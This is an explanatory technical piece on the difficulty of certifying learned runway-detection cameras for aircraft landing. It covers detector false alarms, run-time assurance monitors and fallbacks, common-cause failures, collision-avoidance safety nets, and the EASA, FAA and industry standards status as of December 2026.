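About one alarm in 54 is therefore correct, and 5 in 100,000 approaches are unfamiliar but not detected. If the function gives a dangerous answer on one in ten of these, these errors add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate per approach, fifty times the limit of 10⁻⁷ used earlier for a hazardous failure. To meet that limit, the detector would have to catch 99.9% of unfamiliar approaches instead of 95%, or 99.99% if the function gave a dangerous answer on every undetected one.

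Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed detections but increases the other. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar approaches follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers the share of unfamiliar approaches detected from 95% to 58%. About 37% of alarms would then be correct, but the detector would miss 42 unfamiliar approaches per 100,000 approaches instead of 5. Only a detector that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors.

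These rates are per approach, whereas most published results are per image. A 90-second approach at six images a second has 540 images, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of images would reject about five of them. Software that tracks the runway can continue through isolated rejections, and developers can require several rejections in a row before an alarm. Neither measure helps much with glare or haze, which can trigger the monitor on hundreds of consecutive images.

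### What false alarms cost on approach

At an airline with 400 approaches a week, the 95% detector would raise about 20 false alarms a week and one correct alarm roughly every two and a half weeks. A pilot who can see the runway in clear weather might carry on by eye, but a pilot with no other guidance might have to abandon the approach because of a false alarm. A pilot with another source of guidance would have time to switch to it after an alarm 5 km out, but only seconds after one at a height of 60 m.

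Crews may also stop taking the alarm seriously if it is wrong 53 times out of 54. They would then be more likely to ignore a correct alarm, so the catch rate in practice would be lower than the detector's 95%.

False alarms also cluster in difficult conditions. Most of the valid images that Balduzzi and colleagues' monitor wrongly rejected were hard to see, and haze or a low sun affects every aircraft arriving at that time. The function may therefore become unavailable when it would be most useful to pilots.

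Losing the output of a function that the aircraft can't do without is itself a severe failure. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analysed, for the FAA, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that removes abnormal images. The researchers rate both misleading data from the combined cameras and the loss of data from all three as catastrophic. One failure condition they list is that the filter removes an unfamiliar image and the network produces no output.

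If each filter wrongly shut out its camera on 5% of landings, independently of the others, the aircraft would lose all three cameras on about one landing in 8,000. At one landing per flight hour, that is more than 100,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. The filters would not actually be independent, because a low sun ahead can affect all the cameras at once. Stricter filters would let through less misleading data but make this total loss more frequent.

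### Why detectors are hard to certify

Cima and colleagues call the detector a safety monitor that needs statistical analysis similar to that of the network it protects. They ask applicants to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data pass undetected, which requires a sample of such data. A fair sample of service approaches is at least conceivable for the runway detector. But unfamiliar data include insects on the lens, new kinds of lighting and conditions nobody has thought of, and no sample represents all of these in the right proportions.

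An applicant could instead wait for unfamiliar approaches to occur in service. By the 3/n rule, the detector would have to catch about 3,000 of them in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If unfamiliar approaches make up 0.1% of traffic, collecting that many would take about 3 million approaches, and someone would still have to decide which ones were unfamiliar.

Developers usually choose the unfamiliar test images themselves, so the result depends on their choice. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, the image-property monitor rejected every wrong answer on images with sensor noise but only 16% of those on images with medium frosted blur. A benchmark made only of noisy images would have given it a perfect catch rate. Adding more kinds of degradation makes the test broader, but the average score still depends on how many images of each kind the developer included.

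Detection also has a theoretical limit. Learning theory calls a task learnable if an algorithm with enough examples will very probably get close to the best achievable error for every data distribution in a stated family. A detector trained only on familiar images has to accept the region where those images lie. If unfamiliar images can fall in the same region, for example a distant highway that looks exactly like a runway, no number of familiar examples will show where to draw the boundary. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several theorems showing that detection is not learnable in certain scenarios. It also finds that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

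Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. The ordinary definition requires a single amount of data to be enough for every case in the family. If the amount may vary from case to case, several problems that are impossible under the ordinary definition become learnable.

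Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, but these results rule out a guarantee that holds for any unfamiliar input without further assumptions. An applicant therefore has to state and justify assumptions about what unfamiliar images may look like, which runs into the same difficulty as listing every condition that affects the camera.

### Catching only the harmful errors

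A defender of monitoring can reply that a monitor only has to catch errors large enough to endanger the aircraft within a limited domain, and need not recognise everything unfamiliar.

The consistency check supports this reply. It tests the model's answer against the surveyed shape of the runway instead of relying on a sample of unfamiliar images, so the theorems about such images don't directly apply. It can catch a misplaced corner whether glare, fresh paint or a software fault caused it. However, it misses some of the most harmful errors, such as guidance to the wrong parallel runway. Catching those requires information from outside the image, such as an independent measurement of the aircraft's position.

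The results for the box monitor are less encouraging. Dario and colleagues built it from correct detections and tested whether it caught errors on synthetic images from a fairly narrow domain. It still accepted four out of five errors. Their definition of an error includes loosely drawn boxes that would not endanger an aircraft, so the monitor could catch a higher or lower share of harmful errors.

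Restricting the task to harmful errors does not, by itself, reduce the amount of testing either. Suppose the model makes a harmful error on one approach in 10,000 and the limit is one in ten million. The monitor may then miss only one harmful error in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 harmful errors without a miss, which means flying about 30 million approaches. Showing that a function without a monitor meets the same limit takes the same number of failure-free approaches.

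Producing errors on purpose reduces the number of trials needed. A developer could show in 30,000 approaches without a harmful error that the model's harmful error rate is below one in 10,000. Separately, the developer could cause 3,000 harmful errors with dirty lenses, glare, repainted markings and altered images, and show that the monitor catches them all. This takes 33,000 trials instead of 30 million, but the deliberate errors must resemble those that occur in service. That is plausible for a blurred lens, as in the DLR tape test, because engineers know how cameras go out of focus and can reproduce it. In a broad domain, errors may come from many combinations of light, weather and surface, including some that nobody thought to reproduce.

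## Limiting the harm of perception errors by system design

A monitor that rejects a wrong runway position makes the approach safer only if the aircraft has something else to follow. Designers therefore add other ways to catch and survive the learned model's errors. These include sensors that work without the camera, a checker built by conventional methods, a fallback such as a radio landing aid or a go-around (breaking off the approach and climbing away), and usually a pilot. If these safeguards catch nearly all of the model's errors, the model doesn't have to meet the strictest failure limits.

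The notional aircraft in Durand and colleagues' certification study follows this pattern. Vision is one of three sources of landing guidance, alongside ILS and GPS. Within the vision system, conventional software tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame, and a health monitor checks that the results are consistent.

### The run-time assurance loop

Engineers call the general scheme run-time assurance. Its main reference in aviation is F3269, the *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft wrote it for functions that have not gone through the usual design assurance, including learned ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace run-time assurance to the simplex architecture of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a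 more capable but less trusted one.

For the runway camera, the loop would work like this:

1. The complex function, here the learned runway detector and the guidance calculated from it, normally steers the aircraft.
2. An input manager checks incoming data, for example whether values are in range and whether independently measured quantities agree.
3. A safety monitor compares the function's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with set limits.
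4. When a limit is exceeded, a switch hands over to a recovery function, such as an automatic go-around.
5. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

Every part except the complex function needs conventional assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if the task requires development assurance level A, the components that bound the complex function also require level A.

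F3269 distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from an earlier threshold that triggers the recovery. The gap between them has to allow for every delay. Suppose an aircraft must not sink more than 20 m below the correct path, and an error in its estimated position makes it drift below that path at 2 m/s. If the monitor takes 3 seconds to confirm the error, the switch takes 1 second, and the aircraft takes another 4 seconds to stop drifting, it can sink another 16 m. The threshold can therefore be at most 4 m below the correct path. If the monitor's height measurement is uncertain by several metres, it will raise many false alarms.

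The standard also limits where designers may use such a system. They work out the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, D_M, and those in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, D_RF. The system's coverage is the overlap:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{M}} \cap D_{\text{RF}}$$

ASTM bars use outside this overlap. A designer who finds a gap has to add a monitor or fallback, or exclude those conditions from operation. For example, an approach in fog to a runway with an ILS has a fallback, but it is outside the overlap if no monitor can recognise a misplaced threshold in those conditions.

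### Why perception is hard to check

One of the standard's examples, already in service on US Air Force F-16s, is an automatic system that detects an imminent collision with the ground, takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In this case, the complex function is the pilot. The monitor does not need information about the pilot's intentions because it can compare the aircraft's position and motion with a terrain map.

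A runway detector's output is a measurement of where the aircraft is, so a monitor needs another source of that information to recognise an error. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a circularity in which designers may need assured perception to check quantities that come from perception. A monitor that watches for departures from the operating domain also needs a complete description of that domain, and many detectors of unfamiliar images are themselves learned models.

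Current practice allows a level A wrapper, consisting of monitor, switch and backup, around a complex function developed to level C. Fenn and colleagues list what this requires for a learned function:

- The function must itself meet at least level C, and the designer may take credit for the wrapper only once in the whole design.
- The monitor must correctly detect all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions.
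- No failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think separating the two parts could satisfy the last condition, but are unsure whether a learned function can satisfy the other two. The detection requirement is particularly hard to meet for images. Dario and colleagues point out that the hardest faults to find are triggered by inputs that lie inside the domain and resemble the training data.

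The wrapper also relies on loss of the function being less serious than following a wrong output. This is true for a camera that backs up an ILS, but not for the runway alignment system that the FAA studied, where both failures are catastrophic.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the model makes a harmful error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs on one approach in a million. Now suppose that a share c of the model's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. With p the model's error rate and m the monitor's miss rate for the remaining errors, the rate of undetected errors is

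$$P = p\,\bigl[c + (1-c)\,m\bigr]$$

With c = 10%, this gives about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. The table compares the original monitor with one that is ten times better:

| Share of model errors with a shared cause | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
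| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Once shared causes account for more than about 1% of the model's errors, improving the monitor in other ways hardly helps. Reaching 10⁻⁷ with this model would require shared causes to account for fewer than one error in 10,000, even if the monitor caught every other error. Confirming that in ordinary flight would again take about 30 million approaches.

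A shared cause need not blind the monitor completely. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied the two-channel protection system of a nuclear reactor. They divided the demands on it into types, with f_i the frequency of type i and a_i and b_i the two channels' failure probabilities for that type. If the channels fail independently within each type, the probability that both fail is

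$$\sum_i f_i\, a_i\, b_i = \bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The first term is the product of the two averages. The covariance is positive if demands that are difficult for one channel also tend to be difficult for the other.

Suppose the runway camera's model and monitor each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ on 99% of approaches, and with probability 9% on the other 1%, which have strong glare. Suppose also that their failures are independent both with and without glare. Each then has an average failure rate of about 10⁻³, but both fail on the same approach at a rate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, 81 times the product of the averages.

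One possible remedy is a checker whose failure rate is the same in all conditions, because the covariance is then zero however much the other channel's rate varies. In the example, a checker that fails once in 1,000 approaches regardless of the light would bring the joint rate back to 10⁻⁶. A satellite receiver's failure rate depends little on light and weather, so it can be a better check than an image monitor with the same average failure rate.

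Bishop and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for engineers who know how the checker's failure rate varies across conditions but know only the model's average failure rate. They assume that as many of the model's failures as possible occur in the conditions where the checker is weakest. In the glare example, the bound is 10⁻³ × 9%, or 9 × 10⁻⁵. The reactor had fewer than 20 types of demand, and the hardware's failure rate was fairly constant within each. By contrast, the broad domain has 6,000 combinations of conditions before counting geometry, and the failure rate within each can still vary with unlisted factors.

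### A checker that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is valid in one case even if some approaches are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel that fails with probability p and a second channel so simple that it may have no critical fault. Let q be the probability that the second channel does have a critical fault. They assume the worst case, in which a second channel with such a fault fails whenever the complex channel does. A second channel without one never fails, so the probability that both channels fail is at most p × q.

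Their model was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failure per demand, p, had to be at most 10⁻³. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so one could at least plausibly argue that it had no design faults. If the probability that it did have one, q, were also 10⁻³, the bound on the probability of both systems failing on a demand would be 10⁻⁶. However, assessors are never certain of p and q, and their doubts about the two may be related.

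A "perfect" checker is difficult to build for a runway camera because its whole design must be correct, as well as its code. Valentin and colleagues' geometric consistency check could run on flawless software and still accept a parallel runway of the same size, because that runway's corners would also fit. The checker is certainly imperfect with respect to that error, so q is 1 and the bound is the model's own error rate. A program that compares the camera's position with a satellite position could be simple enough to have no faults, but its result would still depend on the accuracy of the satellite position.

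### Fog, glare and unusual runways

Fog reduces the contrast of the runway for the detector and for any checker that uses the same image. It also affects a second camera on the other wing. Similarly, a low sun ahead of the aircraft causes glare in all forward-facing cameras. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a vision-based landing system to find the conditions under which it can touch down safely. Their method identified a low sun as a condition that might make the landing unsafe.

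Unusual runways can also mislead both channels if their networks were trained on similar images. Both networks have probably seen few runways with a displaced threshold, so both may place the threshold at the start of the pavement. Different sensors don't help if the error is in shared data. If a database gives the wrong position for a runway, a check that uses the same coordinates as the pose solver can miss the resulting error.

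Components that rely on the same processing can also fail together. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, that resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the wing's angle to the airflow. That software had no differently designed backup, although the aircraft's flight control systems use such diversity elsewhere. In a runway system, the network that crops the image could cause a similar shared failure. If it crops the wrong runway, every later component receives a clear picture of a runway, and a check that uses only that crop cannot detect the mistake.

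Some designs deliberately let the checker use the learned system's output. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one for self-driving cars and states that the original safety guarantee still holds if that output comes from a function independent of the one being checked. Its example is lane detection, which the car needs for safe driving anyway. A runway checker that used the detector's own crop would not meet this condition.

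A broader domain brings in more shared causes of failure and makes difficulty vary more. In the glare example, a domain that excluded glare would have a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸. Adding glare on 1% of approaches raises each channel's average failure rate tenfold, but the joint rate by a factor of about 8,000. An applicant who looks only at the two channels' average rates will greatly underestimate the effect of widening the domain.

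Checks by other sensors avoid most of these problems, but only if they measure the right quantity. A misplaced threshold can put the calculated position 300 m too far along the path while leaving the calculated height about right, so a radar altimeter over flat ground would not detect the error. A satellite position accurate to 10 m would reveal it at once, and would also distinguish parallel runways 230 m apart.

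If a good satellite position is available, though, the aircraft could usually land with that instead. The camera is most valuable when satellite signals fail, which is also when this check is unavailable. An inertial system, which tracks movement from accelerations and rotations, can replace the satellite position for a while. Those on airliners typically drift by up to about a nautical mile an hour, or roughly 150 m after five minutes and 300 m after ten. After that, the drift can be as large as the camera error that the check is supposed to reveal.

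### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A checker can do much better if the correct answer for every input is known in advance, as it is for the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Their designers calculate the best advice for every combination of positions and speeds on a grid. The resulting table is too large to store on an aircraft. Even a heavily reduced horizontal version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A small neural network can imitate the table but gets some entries wrong.

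A safety net corrects those entries. Developers run the network on every grid point, compare its answer with the table and store the correct advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the system returns the stored advice if the current input is one of these exceptions, and otherwise uses the network's answer.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets at DLR for two simplified, publicly available systems. The numbers of grid points and exceptions below follow from their results:

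| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions to store | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network and the list of exceptions both fit on current hardware, and on a workstation the system answered in well under a millisecond. The combined output matches the table at every grid point, so the generalisation gap there is zero. Developers can use the whole table for both training and testing, because the grid contains no unseen cases. A poor network lengthens the list of exceptions but does not make the output less correct.

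The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, and there is no proof that the advice stored there is right for the actual state. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for the full circle, or one every 9° if they are evenly spaced. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered the regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

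The tables are also small. Both aircraft in the horizontal system always fly at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. At the same error rate, the list of exceptions would grow from about 190 to about 4 million.

None of this carries over to camera images. There are about 10 to the power of 2.5 million possible 1,024-by-1,024 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, so nobody can test the network on all of them or store the ones it gets wrong. There is also no reference table for images, because a landing network's behaviour "is learned from data, rather than specified by an engineer" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026).

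Developers could still keep a list of runways and sun positions at which the detector has failed and disable it in those conditions. This would be a sensible precaution if they had flight data from many airports. But the list would cover only known failures, whereas the collision-avoidance table shows every failure on the grid.

### The FAA's runway alignment study

In their runway alignment study, published by the FAA in July 2026, Paul and colleagues try to build a safety argument for a level A perception function without such a reference. Their hypothetical system steers the aircraft after touchdown using cameras on the nose and both wings. The network behind each camera estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its nose and that line. A flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot, with or without a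 human who can override it.

The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to assure software that existing standards do not fit. A product must have three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
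- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues first identified failures at each level. The top-level failures are loss of steering and incorrect steering, and the failures below them are lost or misleading camera data. Network failures include missing answers caused by the input filter and wrong answers to slightly distorted images. They also include any wrong answer that could cause a failure higher up, even if the image was ordinary and nobody would expect the network to get every such image right.

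To establish intent, the applicant must show that the requirements are complete and that the development data suit the foreseeable conditions. To establish correctness, the applicant verifies the trained network, and later its version on the aircraft's hardware, with data kept separate from development. Innocuity is harder to establish because nobody can identify the parts of a network that are not needed to meet a requirement. Instead of searching for unneeded parts, the researchers therefore require that the safety assessment identify every potential failure condition of the component and that requirements on the component or on downstream equipment mitigate each one.

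This makes the argument depend on equipment outside the network. Paul and colleagues accept that in most practical cases the foreseeable conditions are "expected to be unbounded", so a network may always encounter an ordinary image that it gets wrong. The network has no other information to detect the mistake with. They therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

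That requirement catches a network that fails alone only if the other two also disagree with each other. It also does nothing if a low sun shifts all three estimates to the same side, because they then agree. If each network were wrong on one landing in 1,000, independently of the others, all three would be wrong on one in a billion, which matches the limit for a catastrophic failure, assuming one landing per flight hour. But if 1% of each network's errors affected all three at once, all three would be wrong on about one landing in 100,000, ten thousand times the limit. The study presents its redundancy only as a simple illustration and does not calculate failure rates.

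The delay matters too. The training images came at one per second, so ten cycles would take 10 seconds. At 30 m/s, an aircraft with a heading error of 2° moves about 10 m sideways in that time. A practical system would need to run much faster, and if nobody were on board the aircraft, some action would also have to follow the announcement.

The weakest step requires identifying every failure condition. The conclusion that no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm follows only if the list is complete, and the study acknowledges that completeness is hard to prove for such systems in real environments. Paul and colleagues recommend that customers, engineers and regulators agree on the foreseeable conditions. Such agreement makes an omission less likely but cannot rule one out.

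The trial network was very simple. It used images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, all from a simulated camera on the right wing of a Cessna on one simulated runway. The images covered morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. A network trained on all four had a combined squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 in the daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. The redundancy depends on how errors by the nose camera and the two wing cameras are related, which data from one camera can't show.

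Paul and colleagues give the argument a structure but no evidence that its premises hold. They leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter, measure a network's failure probability, test whether data represent complex conditions, and detect failures during operation. Much the same problems make a runway detector hard to certify without the Overarching Properties. The structure does make clear which of them the other equipment has to handle.

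### When a fallback exists

What an aircraft can do after rejecting the camera's position depends on the airport, the weather and who is on board:

| Situation | What could reveal a wrong position | What the aircraft can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Runway with an ILS, crew on board | ILS, satellite position, crew | Follow the ILS, or go around |
| Airfield without landing aids, clear day, pilot on board | Satellite position, pilot | Land by eye |
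| The same airfield in fog, satellite signals jammed | Inertial system, for a few minutes | Go around and fly to another airport |
| The same, with nobody on board | Inertial system, for a few minutes | The same, without a pilot to improvise |
| Rolling fast after touchdown | Other cameras, inertial heading | Brake and hold direction |

An aircraft can go around during most of an approach without the camera, because it can climb away on its other instruments. But this only postpones the landing, and if fog or glare caused the go-around, the next attempt will probably meet the same conditions. The aircraft therefore needs enough fuel to reach an airport where it can land without the camera. Soon after touchdown, a go-around may no longer be possible because the remaining runway is too short to take off again.

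Pilots are a strong fallback when they have time to react and something to see. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a camera that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Pilots already look out for these signs, so the camera is an extra layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore grades the loss or malfunction of its alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The camera has to detect a sign from 85 m. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's assumed 3-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking, which leaves a little over a second for detection.

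On approach, an airliner covers about 210 m in those 3 seconds and descends 11 m. A pilot who has been watching the runway can still react at a safe height, but one who first has to work out why the guidance looks wrong may not. Fog also impairs both the pilot's vision and the camera, so the pilot is no longer an independent check. At dusk, however, FAA pilots in the 2021 Florida tests could see the runway when the system did not detect it.

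Many run-time assurance designs still rely on a human. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safety pilot as the usual catch-all recovery function in test programmes for autonomous vehicles, and their learning autopilot uses the pilot as a second backup. One of their uncrewed examples, a DLR cargo aircraft, ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over populated areas. Ending the flight is an acceptable fallback for freight over empty land, but not for an uncrewed air taxi carrying passengers.

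Designers can also reverse the roles and use the camera only when other guidance is unavailable. If satellite guidance and ILS are both unavailable on one approach in 1,000, a camera that misleads the aircraft once in 10,000 uses adds a risk of only 10⁻⁷ per approach, so a backup role is much easier to justify than a primary one. But near a source of jamming, aircraft may lose satellite signals on most approaches. If an airfield there has no ILS, the risk would be close to 10⁻⁴ per approach, even if the fleet average still looked acceptable.

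An operator can often ensure before take-off that an aircraft has another way to land, by requiring enough fuel to reach an airport with an ILS, or by sending uncrewed aircraft to a remote strip only when the weather also allows another landing method. If no other airport is within range and no other guidance works at the destination, rejecting the camera's position estimate leaves the aircraft with no safe way to land. The camera must then meet the failure limit by itself, both for wrong positions and for missing ones.

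## What regulators and standards bodies accept as of December 2026

EASA does not currently accept a learned component in that role. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the agency's 2024 concept paper, under which EASA will "initially accept only applications" whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at development assurance level A or B. An item is a piece of hardware or software with its own assurance level. The constituent includes the code around the model, so a single level B item, even ordinary code that crops the image, disqualifies the application. The model must also be trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), and training must be finished before the model flies.

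Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques. For example, generalisation bounds for deep networks are inconclusive. EASA intends to revisit the limit as techniques improve. Until then, applicants are limited to levels D and C. At level C, the worst failure is major and is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours on a large aeroplane.

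According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let a learned part have a lower assurance level just because it belongs to a larger system. A designer therefore can't bring a landing camera under the limit just by adding a level A monitor. Other protections can still count earlier, when engineers grade how severe a failure would be. The pilots' own lookout counts in this way for the camera that detects No Entry signs.

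The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The agency can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which records an open issue and what the applicant must do about it. For small aeroplanes, EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, from 2021. The 2024 issue includes a visual landing guidance system among its worked examples, but EASA applied the guidelines to these examples only in part, and inclusion does not mean that EASA has approved the system.

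### EASA's proposals since 2025

Several documents are due to replace or supplement the 2024 paper, and none of them is final:

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Comments closed in March; responses still pending in September |
| Second NPA | The same requirements applied to individual domains, such as airworthiness | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
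| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | More techniques and more automation than the 2024 issue | Comments closed on 12 August; still listed as proposed |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft; publication due on 31 December |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) is the source for the September status of the two NPAs. EASA published the first NPA in November 2025 to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation.

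The NPA still limits criticality. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", but does not say where the limit lies. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-training site 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. In DO-278A, the standard for ground-based air traffic software, AL2 corresponds to level B. If the NPA uses the same scale, it would admit some functions whose failure could be hazardous, which the 2024 paper rules out. That would be a considerable relaxation, but it is an inference from a secondary account, and EASA may change the text in response to comments.

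The NPA also restricts how much authority a system may have, since it covers only EASA's Levels 1 and 2. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. A camera that lands an aircraft while a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2. The same camera on an uncrewed air taxi would be Level 3 and so fall outside the proposal, whatever its assurance level. The proposal already sets requirements for Level 2, but Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at that level before 2035.

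EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define the operational domain of each system and show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it. The data sets must be independent of one another, and organisations must be able to trace where the data came from. These requirements resemble DM-08 in the concept paper. The published descriptions include no numerical threshold for sufficient coverage.

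The NPA requires organisations to monitor a system's performance throughout its life in service by setting measurable indicators, detecting deviations and keeping records. For a runway camera, an operator might track how often the camera's position estimate differs from the satellite position at each airport. This could reveal a repainted threshold after a few landings, but it would not protect the first aircraft to arrive, which needs a run-time monitor or another source of guidance. Models must not learn during operation, so developers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

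Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA calls it a "vector of exploration", so including Level 3 does not mean that the agency is ready to approve such systems. A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes several new ideas:

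- The OD and ODD serve as a "proxy" for traceability, because developers can at least show that an output occurred within declared conditions.
- An application that makes operations safer overall can earn a reduction of one assurance level. The reduction is not available for the most catastrophic failures, and the level can't go below a set floor.
- Systems can run in "shadow operations" to collect data in service before anyone relies on them.

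The proxy is useful for deciding which evidence applies to a given flight. It is less useful for showing that a detector's output is correct, because the detector can misplace the runway threshold even on an approach that meets every declared condition.

The one-level reduction could matter more for landing. Suppose a camera guides a light aircraft to a runway after its only pilot has collapsed and satellite signals have failed. If a wrong position is classified as hazardous, the camera would normally need level B. The likely alternative is a crash, so the applicant could argue for level C, which the 2024 limit allows. The camera would still need evidence for level C, and the applicant would have to show the overall benefit to an EASA board.

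Neither EASA's announcement nor the blog post says whether Proposed Issue 03 keeps the exclusion of levels A and B. The post says that scrutiny increases with the assurance level and that off-the-shelf models face strict criticality limits. Applicants would be wise to plan for the 2024 limit until EASA publishes a final text that changes it.

### The joint standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details of compliance. For example, EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C for airborne software, so a developer can prepare largely the same evidence for each. ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to serve the same purpose for machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International has worked on such standards since 2019, and its members include regulators.

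In August 2025, the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target date for the document. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and gives 7 December as the date of the next meeting. Supporting information and worked use cases are not due until June 2027. The title has also changed from "Development and Assurance guidelines" to "Development and Assurance considerations", which may mean the document will be less prescriptive.

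Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's first release covers only levels C and D, and that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for level A or B, which apply to functions whose failure would have the most severe effects. The committee is international and includes manufacturers, and it has stopped at the same limit as EASA, so the obstacle is not only EASA's caution.

In their account, the standard follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance and leaves the existing software and hardware standards unchanged. Developers must check that the network still performs as it did in training once it is installed on the aircraft. Its performance could change because the aircraft's computer is less powerful and may, for instance, store the network's numbers with fewer digits. Developers have to check this in the complete system or software, because tests of individual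 items can't show it.

The public accounts do not specify how finely developers must divide the ODD or how much of it the data must cover. Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's two chairs, is first author of the 2023 paper that sorts data into nominal cases, edge cases, outliers and novelties, so the standard may well use similar categories. These would give developers and regulators a common vocabulary, but applicants would still have to justify their own list of conditions.

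EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to cover air traffic services as well as aircraft, and to reflect experience from many projects. The FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished model.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA has written fewer rules than EASA. The Air Current reported that the agency released its first AI roadmap on 24 July 2024, more than four years after EASA's. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out guiding principles instead of detailed requirements. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA wants to use existing certification processes wherever they work, begin with less critical functions, and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It will at first approve only "learned" AI, which is fixed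 before use, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

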